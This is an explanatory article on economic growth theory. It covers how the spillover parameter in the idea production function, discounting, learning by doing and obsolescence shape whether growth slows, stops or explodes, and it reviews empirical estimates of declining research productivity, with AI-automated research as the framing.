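# Economic growth when AI automates research: how growth can slow for ever without reaching a ceiling

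## How ideas drive growth, and what a negative spillover is

Economic growth is the rise in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Growth theory attributes most of the long-run rise in output per person to new ideas, which are better designs, methods and recipes that turn the same materials and hours of work into more of what people want. Until now, people have found those ideas. If artificial intelligence (AI) takes over that work, growth might change a great deal or only a little. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey models whose results range from a lower growth rate to infinite output at a finite date. Much of the difference between these results depends on how much each discovery helps or hinders the next.

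### Levels and rates

An economy's level of income is how much it produces per person, and its growth rate is the percentage by which that level rises in a year. In *Growth and Ideas* (2004), the economist Charles Jones puts income per person in the United States at about $1,800 in 1850 and $33,000 when he was writing. The level rose eighteenfold, at an average rate of just under 2 per cent a year.

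The table shows three imaginary economies that all start at a level of 100 and a growth rate of 2 per cent. The growth rate at each date is in brackets.

| Year | Exponential | Sub-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) |
| 25 | 165 (2%) | 150 (1.3%) | 200 (4%) |
| 40 | 223 (2%) | 180 (1.1%) | 500 (10%) |
| 49 | 266 (2%) | 198 (1.0%) | 5,000 (100%) |
| 100 | 739 (2%) | 300 (0.7%) | none: infinite at year 50 |

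Under exponential growth, the percentage growth rate stays constant. In the sub-exponential economy it falls towards zero, because the economy gains the same 2 points every year on an ever larger base. By year 1,000 its level is 2,100 and its growth rate is below 0.1 per cent, but it keeps gaining 2 points a year and has no ceiling. A falling rate alone is not enough to tell whether a ceiling exists. An economy whose yearly gains kept halving, from 2 points to 1 to half a point and so on, would also slow towards zero, but it would never get past 104.

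In the hyperbolic economy, the growth rate rises in proportion to the level of output. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12½ and the third 6¼, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a "Type II" growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their milder "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date. Physics rules out infinite output and, as Trammell and Korinek point out, eternal exponential growth too. All such paths are best read as descriptions of a limited period, before land, energy or something else constrains growth.

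### Why ideas raise output per person

Only one workshop can use a lathe at a time, but any number can use its design at once. Economists call the lathe a rival good and the design a non-rival good, and Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on the difference. His example is a firm that makes computer disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the total storage the firm produces, without any more design work. If the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times the original storage. Doubling the design effort along with the factories and workers therefore more than doubles the storage produced.

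As Jones stresses, output per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. If a country's population doubles and its stock of machines does not, each worker has half as many machines but can still use every design.

### Why technology that augments labour sets the pace

Capital-augmenting technology raises output as if the economy had more capital (machines, buildings and equipment), and labour-augmenting technology raises it as if the economy had more workers. Which of them can sustain growth depends on how easily capital and labour can replace each other.

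The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures this. If the price of one input falls by 1 per cent relative to another, buyers raise the relative quantity they use by ε per cent. Inputs are gross complements when ε is below 1, so the scarcer one limits output, and gross substitutes when ε is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the extreme case of complements, ε = 0, with left and right shoes. Food and other goods are less strict complements, and people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. Handmade and factory-made goods are substitutes, and people spent a larger share on factory goods as they grew plentiful.

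Suppose an economy produces 100 from 100 units of capital and 100 units of effective labour. If ε = ½, output is the harmonic mean of the two inputs, so ten times the capital raises output only to 182, and no amount of capital can raise it past 200. If ε = 2, ten times the capital raises output to 433, and more capital raises it without limit.

Saving can add to an economy's capital but not to its workforce. When capital and labour are gross complements, the way past the limit is to make labour more productive. If new methods double what each hour of work achieves, the limit in the first economy rises from 200 to 400, and with enough saving, capital grows to match. Capital, effective labour and output can then all grow steadily at the rate of labour-augmenting progress. Output per person is then roughly proportional to the knowledge stock A, an index of productive ideas, and grows as fast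 as A does. In a later version of their survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) interpret the evidence as showing that ε between capital and labour is 1 or below today, and put labour-augmenting progress in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution at roughly 2 per cent a year.

AI makes it important to distinguish physical labour, such as lifting, assembling and driving, from cognitive labour, which is the work of thinking, whether a person or a machine does it. Aghion and colleagues separate the two in one of their models by giving cognitive tasks their own productivity term. Progress augments cognitive labour when it makes a given amount of thinking accomplish more. Running a second copy of an AI model on a second set of chips adds cognitive labour, while a better statistical method, which both copies and any human analyst can use, augments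 it. If the method lets one hour of analysis do what two hours did before, effective cognitive labour has doubled with no new analysts or chips, but an hour of bricklaying produces the same amount as before.

### The idea production function

So far A has simply grown. Most research-based growth models explain its growth with some version of one equation, the idea production function:

dA/dt = c · A^φ · R^λ

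The left side is the flow of new ideas per year. On the right, c is a constant that sets the scale and R is the research input, the effective quantity of research work. In the models of the 1990s, R was a count of researchers or of their skills. More recent work defines it more broadly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how AI might speed up technology, combines cognitive labour with physical inputs such as laboratories and equipment. It gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because wages make up about 70 per cent of research spending in American data. With that weight, 10 per cent more cognitive labour with the same laboratories and equipment gives about 7 per cent more research input.

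The exponent λ, the research scale parameter, gives the percentage rise in new ideas from 1 per cent more research input. If λ is 1, twice the researchers find twice as many ideas. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. At λ = ½, for example, twice the researchers find only 41 per cent more ideas.

The exponent φ, the spillover parameter, describes how an economy's existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Its value depends on two effects. One is that earlier ideas help later research. Romer compares two engineers with the same schooling, one working today and one a century ago. The modern engineer is more productive because others have solved many design problems in between. This help is called a "spillover" because the people who came up with the earlier ideas aren't paid for it. The inventor of a patented widget can stop others from making widgets, but not from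 reading the patent and learning something useful for a different invention.

Earlier ideas help researchers find new ones, but researchers also tend to take the easy ideas first. Jones compares this to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch may make the next fish harder to find. The parameter φ is the net result of these two effects. If φ is above 0, the help from earlier ideas is stronger, and a given research team finds more new ideas each year as A rises. If φ is below 0, the loss of easy ideas is stronger, and the same team finds fewer.

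Dividing both sides of the equation by A turns the flow of ideas into a percentage growth rate, g:

g = c · A^(−β) · R^λ, where β = 1 − φ

The difficulty parameter β measures how fast the growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates, with research input held fixed. The next table shows the effect of doubling A when growth starts at 2 per cent. The figures in the last column hold if λ is 1.

| φ | β | New ideas per year, same research | Growth rate, same research | Research needed to keep growth at 2% |
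|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | twice as many | 2% | the same |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 41% more | 1.4% | 41% more |
| 0 | 1 | the same | 1% | twice as much |
| −1 | 2 | half as many | 0.5% | four times as much |

The three economies in the earlier table follow this equation with research input held fixed. The exponential economy has φ = 1, the sub-exponential one φ = 0 and the hyperbolic one φ = 2. With a fixed research staff, growth explodes for any φ above 1 and slows towards zero for any φ below 1. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), a simulation study of automation, builds on this pattern for φ of 1 and below.

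### Two meanings of "negative"

In the row for φ = 0.5, researchers find more new ideas each year than the year before, so earlier knowledge helps them. The growth rate still falls, because the yearly flow of new ideas rises by a smaller percentage than the stock of ideas. Some authors call spillovers negative only when φ is below 0, so that the yearly flow shrinks. Others call them negative whenever the growth rate falls as A rises, which needs only φ below 1. From here on, "negative spillover" has the first meaning. With a fixed research effort, a negative spillover is enough to slow growth, but growth can also slow without one.

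The value of φ also depends on how we measure knowledge. Jones allows output per person to rise with some power of A instead of in proportion to it. Suppose A counts designs, φ is 0.5, and productivity rises only with the fourth root of A. If we redefine A as productivity, β becomes 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2, so φ becomes −1. Both versions describe the same economy with the same slowing growth, but the spillover is positive in the first and negative in the second. The sign of φ therefore means little unless we know what A measures. Here, A always measures productivity.

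### Romer's economy and Jones's economy

Romer set φ and λ both equal to 1. The growth rate is then c · R, so a constant research staff sustains constant growth for ever, and doubling the staff doubles the growth rate. Theories in which a constant research effort can sustain a constant growth rate are called fully endogenous growth theories. Romer wrote that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He noted that if A entered the equation less than proportionally, skilled people would gradually move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow. He kept φ = 1 partly for convenience, and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out.

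The equation implies that growth should accelerate in an economy whose research staff is growing. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial economies contradicts this, because the number of researchers had risen greatly without a matching rise in growth. To fix this, he kept Romer's framework but let φ be below 1.

This small change has a large consequence. For g to stay constant while A rises, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. In growth rates, λ times the growth of research input must equal β times the growth of knowledge, and so

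g = (λ/β) × the growth rate of R.

If β = 2 and λ = 1, every doubling of knowledge, A, requires four times as much research to keep the growth rate constant. If the number of researchers rises by 1 per cent a year, it quadruples in about 139 years. Knowledge doubles in that time, growing by about 0.5 per cent a year. If the number of researchers stops rising, the growth rate gradually falls towards zero.

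An economy can escape this for a while by moving a larger share of its people into research. In the example, doubling that share eventually leaves A 41 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, and growth then settles back to 0.5 per cent. The share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so in the long run the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because growth comes from deliberate research, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the theory takes as given. William Nordhaus derived a version of this result in 1969, before Jones's paper, and, as Jones recounts, called it "peculiar".

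Alwyn Young and others disputed this in the late 1990s. They argued that a larger population also develops more kinds of product, so research effort spreads over more product lines, the effort per line stays constant, and a fixed population can still have steady growth. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, answered that this works only if φ equals 1 within each product line and the number of lines rises exactly in proportion to population. That objection is fair, though it does not show that the conditions fail. His own version requires only that φ be below 1.

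In all of these models, people do the research, which is why Jones's growth rate depends on population. If machines did the research instead, the research input could grow even if the population did not, because an economy can build more machines out of its own output, which rises with A. But this would not make new ideas any easier to find.

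## An economy with a fixed number of human researchers

If a country's population stops growing and the number of researchers stays fixed for ever, the growth rate in Jones's model falls towards zero. Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, concluded that "the development of the economy grinds to a halt". But income can keep rising without limit even as its growth rate falls towards zero. Groth, Koch and Steger (2010), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, worked out whether it does so when population is constant, a case that they believed nobody had yet explored in Jones's model. They thought the case mattered in practice because no population can grow for ever.

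### Regular growth

Groth and colleagues call growth "regular" if the growth rate declines in proportion to itself. If g is the growth rate and d is a constant, then

(dg/dt) / g = −d · g

They call d the damping coefficient. If d = 1 and growth is 2 per cent a year, the growth rate shrinks by 2 per cent a year, so a year later it is about 1.96 per cent. Once growth is down to 1 per cent, the growth rate shrinks by only 1 per cent a year. The growth rate therefore falls more and more slowly, and never reaches zero.

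To find the path of the level, start with 1/g, which rises as growth slows. Its rate of change is −(dg/dt)/g², and by the definition above this equals d. So 1/g goes up by d every year. If growth starts at g0, then after t years

g(t) = g0 / (1 + d·g0·t)

The growth rate is the slope of the logarithm of the level x. Adding up the growth rates from year 0 to year t therefore gives ln x(t) = ln x0 + (1/d) · ln(1 + d·g0·t), and so

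x(t) = x0 · (1 + d·g0·t)^(1/d)

This formula covers everything from exponential growth to stagnation. The table shows what it gives when growth starts at 2 per cent.

| d | Name | Level after 100 years | Growth rate by then | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exponential | 7.4 times the start | 2% | 35 years | 35 years |
| 0.5 | More than arithmetic | 4 times | 1% | 41 years | 59 years |
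| 1 | Arithmetic | 3 times | 0.67% | 50 years | 100 years |
| 3 | Less than arithmetic | 1.9 times | 0.29% | 117 years | 933 years |
| Infinity | Stagnation | no change | 0% | never | never |

The yearly gains rise when d is between 0 and 1 and shrink when d is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^d times as long as the one before it, or eight times as long when d = 3. A negative d would give hyperbolic growth, which Groth and colleagues accept only as a description of a temporary phase.

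The formula doesn't work far into the past. With d = 1 and growth of 2 per cent today, it puts the level at zero 50 years ago. The economists Hakenes and Irmen had argued that this makes such a formula implausible as a law for technical knowledge. Groth and colleagues disagree because a pattern of growth may hold in one period and not in others. Their argument seems right for a constant research staff, since the number of researchers was not constant in the past. Groth and colleagues also found positive damping coefficients in the postwar incomes of a sample of rich countries.

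### Why knowledge has no ceiling

When the number of researchers is constant, each 1 per cent rise in knowledge (A) lowers its growth rate by β per cent. This is regular growth with a damping coefficient of d = β = 1 − φ. Groth and colleagues set λ to 1, but with a constant number of researchers, any other value would change only the initial growth rate.

A negative spillover therefore means a damping coefficient above 1. With φ = −2 (so d = 3) and knowledge starting at 100, the researchers add 2 points in the first year, about 0.55 in year 100 and about 0.13 in year 1,000.

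With a fixed number of researchers, knowledge has no ceiling, even when its yearly gains keep shrinking. Shrinking gains can add up to a finite total, as they do when they halve every year, but here the yearly gain depends only on how much people already know. Suppose that φ = −2 and that knowledge had a ceiling at 1,000, ten times its starting level. At 1,000, the same researchers would still add a hundredth of what they added at the start, or 0.02 points a year, and below 1,000 they would add more. Knowledge would therefore eventually pass 1,000, so 1,000 cannot be a ceiling. The same argument works for any other proposed ceiling and for any negative φ, however far below zero.

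With d = 3, however, the economy takes 16,650 years to reach ten times its starting level, compared with 450 years with d = 1 and 115 years with exponential growth. Young's phrase is wrong about the long run, but after the first few centuries, someone living in this economy would find it hard to tell such slow growth from a halt.

### Why output can slow less than knowledge

People consume output, and output growth need not slow at the same pace as the growth of knowledge. For example, if output rises with the square of knowledge, its damping coefficient is half that of knowledge, because squaring the formula for knowledge doubles the exponent 1/d. Anything else that makes output rise more than proportionally with knowledge has a similar effect.

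Groth and colleagues write output as

Y = A^σ · K^α · (uL)^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is the workforce and u is the share of it that works in production instead of research. The exponent α is capital's share of income, roughly one third. The exponent σ is the percentage by which output rises when knowledge rises by 1 per cent and capital and labour stay the same. It equals 1 − α if A measures the productivity of labour, as it does here. A higher σ would make output slow less relative to knowledge, but that is partly a matter of how one measures knowledge.

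Capital makes a more substantial difference. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, the discussion paper behind the published article, derived a path on which society keeps saving a constant share of its output and capital grows faster than output. The damping coefficient of output is then

(1 − α)(1 − φ) / (σ + α(1 − φ))

With α = 1/3 and φ = −2, this is 1.2 for output and 3 for knowledge. With the same α and φ = −1, it is exactly 1 for output, so output rises by the same amount every year even though researchers find fewer ideas each year.

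Suppose again that φ = −2 and that knowledge initially grows at 2 per cent a year. Over a century, knowledge rises to 1.9 times its starting level, output to 5.1 times and capital to 35 times. Capital per unit of output therefore rises about sevenfold.

This seems too optimistic, for two reasons. First, the production function above has an elasticity of substitution, ε, of exactly 1 between capital and labour. If ε is below 1, output per person ends up proportional to A and slows just as much. Second, the return on capital falls towards zero along this path, so people would have to keep saving for almost no return, and they will not do that if they care less about the future than about the present.

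Resource economists had studied similar growth paths decades earlier, in economies that need an exhaustible resource, such as oil, and replace it with capital as it runs down. Solow and Stiglitz showed in 1974 that, without technical progress, such an economy cannot sustain consumption per person if its population grows exponentially. Mitra showed in 1983 that it can if population growth is "quasi-arithmetic". *Constant Savings Rates and Quasi-Arithmetic Population Growth Under Exhaustible Resource Constraints* (Asheim, Buchholz and colleagues, 2005) defines this as growth in which population is proportional to (1 + μt)^ω, where μ and ω are constants. When ω is positive, this is regular growth with a damping coefficient of 1/ω.

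Asheim and colleagues studied economies that save a constant share of output, in which the ratio of capital to output rises linearly, as it does for Groth and colleagues. If the saving rate, after allowing for population growth, equals the resource's share of income, consumption per person stays constant. This is Hartwick's rule, under which a society invests everything it earns from the resource. If society saves more, consumption per person rises without limit at a rate that falls towards zero, provided capital's share of income is large enough. They also considered quasi-arithmetic technical progress, which lets a society maintain its consumption while investing only part of its resource income. They took the paths of population and technology as given, whereas Groth and colleagues derived the path of technology from a society's decisions about research.

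### Discounting can end research

So far the number of researchers has been fixed, whatever it costs to employ them. In the model of Groth and colleagues, a social planner chooses that number by dividing the workforce between production and research. The planner also divides output between consumption and investment, and makes both choices to maximise total welfare over all time. The planner may discount future welfare at a rate ρ. If ρ is 1 per cent a year, welfare a century from now counts about 37 per cent as much as welfare today.

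The result depends on the spillover, on population and on discounting:

| Spillover | Population | Discount rate | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 1 | constant | above zero | exponential growth (Romer's case) |
| φ below 1 | growing | above the rate of population growth | exponential growth (Jones's case) |
| φ below 1 | constant | above zero | research ends and consumption stops growing |
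| φ below 1 | constant | zero | regular growth without limit |

The published article gives the wrong growth rate of consumption per person for an economy with a growing population. It states the rate as n/(1 − φ), where n is the population growth rate. *Errata to When economic growth is less than exponential*, by Groth, Koch and Steger, corrects this to σn/((1 − α)(1 − φ)) and fixes some slips in a later part of the article. The two expressions are equal when σ = 1 − α, and the corrections do not affect the results for a constant population.

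With a constant population and φ below 1, any positive discount rate is enough to stop growth. Suppose that everyone works in production and the planner considers moving one person into research for a year. The economy loses a year of that person's output. In return it gets a slightly higher A for ever, and at a discount rate of 1 per cent a permanent gain is worth 100 times its yearly amount. As A rises, a year of research raises it by a smaller and smaller percentage, but still costs the same share of output. When A measures the productivity of labour, the cost and the gain are equal at the point where

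c · L · A^(−β) = ρ

The left side is how fast knowledge would grow if the whole workforce did research. The planner therefore stops research once this rate no longer exceeds the discount rate.

This lets us calculate the ceiling. Suppose one worker in ten does research, knowledge grows at 2 per cent a year and λ is 1. The whole workforce could then make knowledge grow at 20 per cent a year. If the discount rate ρ is 1 per cent, research ends when A^β has risen twentyfold. Knowledge stops at 400 times its starting level if β is 0.5, at 20 times if β is 1, and at only 2.7 times if β is 3. Lowering the discount rate to 0.1 per cent raises that last ceiling to only 5.8 times. With a strongly negative spillover, then, even a patient society stops research after a fairly small gain in knowledge. That gain could still take a long time, since at β = 3 a constant staff would need more than 300 years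 to bring knowledge to 2.7 times its starting level.

At a discount rate of zero, a permanent gain outweighs any temporary loss, so research never ends. It doesn't take over the whole economy, because later generations are richer and value extra consumption less. Groth and colleagues measure this effect with a parameter θ. When consumption rises by 1 per cent, the value of a little more of it falls by θ per cent. They need θ to be somewhat above 1, or the planner would keep putting off consumption for ever. With θ = 3, φ = −2 and α = 1/3, the planner keeps about 17 per cent of the workforce in research permanently and saves about 24 per cent of output.

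Without discounting, total welfare over infinite time can be infinite, so the planner cannot always choose between paths by comparing their totals. Groth and colleagues call a path optimal if its running total of welfare does not, in the long run, fall below that of any other possible path. They show that an economy that starts close to their regular growth path converges to it. They could not prove that this path is optimal, and in the discussion paper they call its optimality a conjecture.

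This makes Young's remark more defensible. He argued that if researchers do not become more productive along with everyone else, labour will move out of research and into production "and growth will cease". Groth and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a planner who discounts the future, as the households in Young's model do. Young's mistake was to infer that an economy stops developing if its growth rate tends to zero. That follows only if society also gradually gives up on research.

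Cabo, Martín-Herrán and Martínez-García (2016), in *Unbounded growth in the Neoclassical growth model with non-constant discounting*, replaced the usual constant discount rate with one that is high for the near future and very low for the distant future, which is closer to what many psychological studies find. Their economy has a constant population, no technical progress and capital that never wears out. If the discount rate falls towards zero for the distant future, consumption can grow without limit at an ever lower rate. If it levels off above zero, consumption stops growing, as it does with a constant rate. People with such preferences keep wanting to revise their earlier plans, and the model assumes that they foresee this and allow for it. The model doesn't include research, so it doesn't show whether a falling discount rate would also keep researchers at work.

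### When ideas come from ordinary work

Charles Jones asked Groth and colleagues whether unbounded regular growth could occur with a positive discount rate, and suggested that they look at learning by doing. This means that people discover better methods in the course of their ordinary work. The equation for knowledge becomes

dA/dt = c · A^φ · L

and nobody has to leave production for A to rise. Knowledge follows the same path as it does with a constant research staff, with a damping coefficient of 1 − φ, however impatient people are. Groth and colleagues themselves remark that the result is perhaps no surprise, since nothing the planner does can affect learning.

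In this model capital wears out, and the discount rate still affects saving because people stop raising the ratio of capital to output once the return on capital has fallen to that rate. The ratio then stays constant, so it no longer adds to growth. If A measures the productivity of labour, output ends up slowing exactly as much as knowledge does, with a damping coefficient of 3 at φ = −2 instead of 1.2, but it still grows without bound.

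The same reasoning applies to a country whose government has a policy of employing a fixed number of researchers. Discounting can put a ceiling on knowledge only by changing how many people do research.

The third model in the paper is intermediate between planned research and learning that uses no resources. Equipment has become steadily cheaper relative to other goods since the Second World War, and Groth and colleagues attribute this to learning that occurs through investment. In their model, a 1 per cent rise in an economy's cumulative investment raises the quality of its new machines by b per cent. When capital's share is one third and population is constant, growth is exponential at b = 2 and explosive above that. At b = 1 output rises by a constant amount each year, and at b = 0.5 output has a damping coefficient of 3. A positive discount rate does not stop growth in this model, even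 though people choose how much to invest.

The result depends heavily on which kind of investment people learn from. Groth and colleagues assume that they learn from gross investment, which includes the replacement of worn-out machines. An economy that only maintains its capital still builds machines every year, so people keep learning, and the better machines make some further investment worthwhile. Boucekkine, del Río and Licandro had assumed in 2003 that people learn only from net investment, meaning additions to the capital stock. With a constant population and b below 2, growth then stops completely, because people learn nothing from merely maintaining capital. In these models, growth continues if the activity that produces ideas would go on even in an economy that had stopped growing. Ordinary work and the replacement of machines would go on, but research might not if people do it only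 for the sake of growth.

### When knowledge becomes obsolete

In all of the models so far, knowledge never falls. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, published in October 2026, drop this assumption. They build on the growth model of Robert Solow, in which people save a constant share of output, and add a research sector that also gets constant shares of labour and saving. Time moves in separate periods, and a fraction δ of knowledge becomes obsolete in each one. In the simplest version, where research needs only people and existing knowledge,

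next period's A = (1 − δ) · A + c · A^φ · R^λ

If the number of researchers is constant, obsolescence alone is enough to create a ceiling. New ideas shrink as a fraction of existing knowledge until they only just replace what drops out of use. Suppose δ is 2 per cent and knowledge grows by 2 per cent a period, so researchers are adding 4 per cent. Growth stops when they add only 2 per cent. With β = 1 this happens when knowledge has doubled, and with β = 3 when it is just 26 per cent higher. Le Van and colleagues show that long-run growth in their model falls to zero as population growth does.

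A constant rate of obsolescence is hard to justify when A measures productivity, as it does here. A firm's old design loses its value when a rival brings out a better one, but society does not become less productive as a result. The assumption would fit better if old methods stopped working, for example because pests became resistant to a pesticide.

Obsolescence combined with a strongly negative spillover can also make knowledge swing up and down around its long-run path. Le Van and colleagues prove that a cycle of two periods exists if

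φ + 1 + (1 − φ)(1 − δ) / G^(λ/(1 − φ)) < 0

where G is the factor by which population, and with it the research staff, grows each period. When half of all knowledge becomes obsolete each period, λ is 0.4 and population grows by 10 per cent a period, the condition holds for φ below −2.96.

The cycle comes from a delayed response. When knowledge is above its long-run path, new ideas are so hard to find that researchers find too few to make up for obsolescence, and by the next period knowledge has dropped below the path. Ideas are then easy to find, so researchers find many and knowledge overshoots again. With φ = −3.5 and the other numbers as before, an economy that starts 10 per cent above its path is 9 per cent below it one period later, then 16 per cent above, then 13 per cent below. It eventually alternates between about 33 per cent above and 15 per cent below. With φ = −2 the response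 is weaker, and the swings die out.

Under a stricter condition, cycles of every length exist, although an economy need not settle into any particular one. In this example, the condition holds when φ is below about −6.64. Cycles can also occur when research needs money as well as people. Higher output then pays for more research, which partly offsets the negative spillover.

Le Van and colleagues present these cycles only as a theoretical possibility. They cite an estimate that φ is about −2 for the United States, which is in the stable range. With a constant research staff, their condition simplifies to φ < 1 − 2/δ. To satisfy it, φ must be below −3 if half of all knowledge becomes obsolete each period, and below −99 if only 2 per cent does. If nothing becomes obsolete, no value of φ satisfies the condition, and the constant staff keeps adding to knowledge in every period.

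## The measured record of research effort and growth

Governments have measured research spending and productivity for decades, so economists can check whether the same amount of research yields less growth than it used to. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) did this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by calculating research productivity, which they define as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. This ratio would stay constant in Romer's economy, but it falls as knowledge accumulates if β is above 0.

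"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the earnings of college graduates. This gives the number of graduates the money could hire, although some of it pays for laboratories and equipment. Spending alone would overstate the growth in research effort, because wages rise with productivity and even a constant staff costs more each year. For the American economy as a whole, the paper measures growth by total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of capital and labour.

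By this count, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth fell by nearly half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1 per cent a year, and halved about every 14 years.

The fall in research productivity gives an estimate of β. If λ is 1, research productivity equals c · A^(−β), so β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which A grows. Research productivity fell by 5.1 per cent a year and total factor productivity, A, grew by about 1.65 per cent a year, so β is about 3.1 and the returns ratio, λ/β, is about 1/3. To keep growth steady, research effort has to grow about three times as fast as total factor productivity.

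As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, so graduates' average earnings may understate how fast pay has risen for equally talented people. In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues allow for this by adding 1 percentage point a year to wage growth, which lowers β to 2.5. If they divide by GDP per person instead of graduates' earnings, β is 2.6. They also count researchers abroad, since Americans use foreign ideas too. The number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose 3.4-fold after 1981, and with these broader counts research productivity falls by at least a comparable amount.

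### Chips, crops, medicines and firms

If research has spread over more products, as Young argued, research productivity could fall for the whole economy while staying constant for each product. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at single products and firms. The table shows their main results. Where there are two figures, the first counts only research on better seeds, and the second adds research on protecting crops.

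| What grows | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.1 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| US farm productivity | 1970–2007 | −3.7% | 2.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 6.3 or 3.8 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 |
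| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or about −1 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | not estimated |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

AI runs on computer chips, and the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Yet β for chips is only 0.2, because the number of transistors grew by about 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, but each percentage point of decline came with far more progress.

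American farmers' yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Yields grew fairly steadily while research on improving them expanded several times over, so research productivity fell. The exception is cotton, for which the broader count of research shows a small rise in research productivity. Yields also depend on weather, pests and how much fertiliser farmers use, so they are an imperfect measure of ideas.

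In medicine, drug companies' research spending, measured in effective researchers, rose ninefold, but the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year showed little trend. Research productivity fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then recovered somewhat, to a fifth of its 1970 level in 2014. The figure in the table is based on the number of new drugs each year, while the other rows measure new ideas as a percentage of the existing stock. By that standard, the figure understates the decline. A count of drugs also gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor product. For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues instead compared falls in death rates with the number of scientific papers on each disease.

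For firms listed on American stock exchanges, they measured growth by sales, market value, employment and sales per employee. Research productivity fell on all four measures, by between 4.5 and 14.5 per cent a year. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, repeated the analysis with three decades of data on firms in China and Germany and found a decline there too.

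Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the study, questions why a constant percentage should be the benchmark for "harder". If φ = 0, for example, research productivity falls even though each researcher adds as much to A as before. In the American economy, research productivity fell by either measure. The percentage that each researcher adds fell 41-fold, but total factor productivity rose a little more than threefold over the period, so the absolute amount fell about twelvefold. For chips, the percentage fell but the absolute amount rose, with each researcher adding over 100,000 times as many transistors as in 1971.

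### Whether researchers have become less able

Counts of researchers may overstate the rise in research effort. When few people do research, they tend to be the most talented at it. As the profession expands, it draws in less able people, so the number of researchers rises faster than the amount of research they can do. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate this effect from the distribution of earnings in different sectors and conclude that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially.

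Suppose that productivity doubles while the number of researchers rises eightfold, which gives a returns ratio of 1/3. The number of researchers rises eightfold because population doubles and the share of people who do research quadruples. Population growth adds people of every ability in the same proportions as before, so it doubles effective research. Raising the share brings in less able researchers. If this halves average ability, quadrupling the share only doubles effective research. Effective research therefore rises fourfold in total, and the ratio is 1/2.

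Ekerdt and Wu get a ratio of about 3/5 with their correction. The correction depends on how well earnings indicate a talent for research, and people who would have made good researchers may earn a lot in other jobs for reasons unrelated to that talent.

Ekerdt and Wu call this part of the decline transitional because the share of people in research cannot rise for ever. Once it stops rising, researchers' average ability stops falling, and only the lasting difficulty of research matters. In Jones's model, long-run growth is the ratio times population growth. If population grows by 0.5 per cent a year, a ratio of 1/3 gives long-run growth of 0.17 per cent and a ratio of 3/5 gives 0.3 per cent. Both are a small fraction of the 2 per cent usual in rich countries. The correction makes more difference if machines do the research, because copies of the same AI model are all equally able.

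### What the ratio leaves open

Estimates of this kind do not show whether the spillover is negative. When growth is steady, the growth rates of research and knowledge determine only the ratio λ/β, so any λ and β with that ratio fit equally well. American productivity growth fell gradually over the period, so the steady-growth condition holds only approximately. The next table shows the spillover parameter φ that each ratio implies for different values of λ.

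| λ | φ if the ratio is 1/3 | φ if the ratio is 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −0.67 |
| 0.75 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

The spillover is negative only if λ is above 1/3 when the ratio is 1/3, or above 3/5 when the ratio is 3/5. Research productivity could have fallen because earlier discoveries used up the easy ideas, or because more researchers meant more duplicated work.

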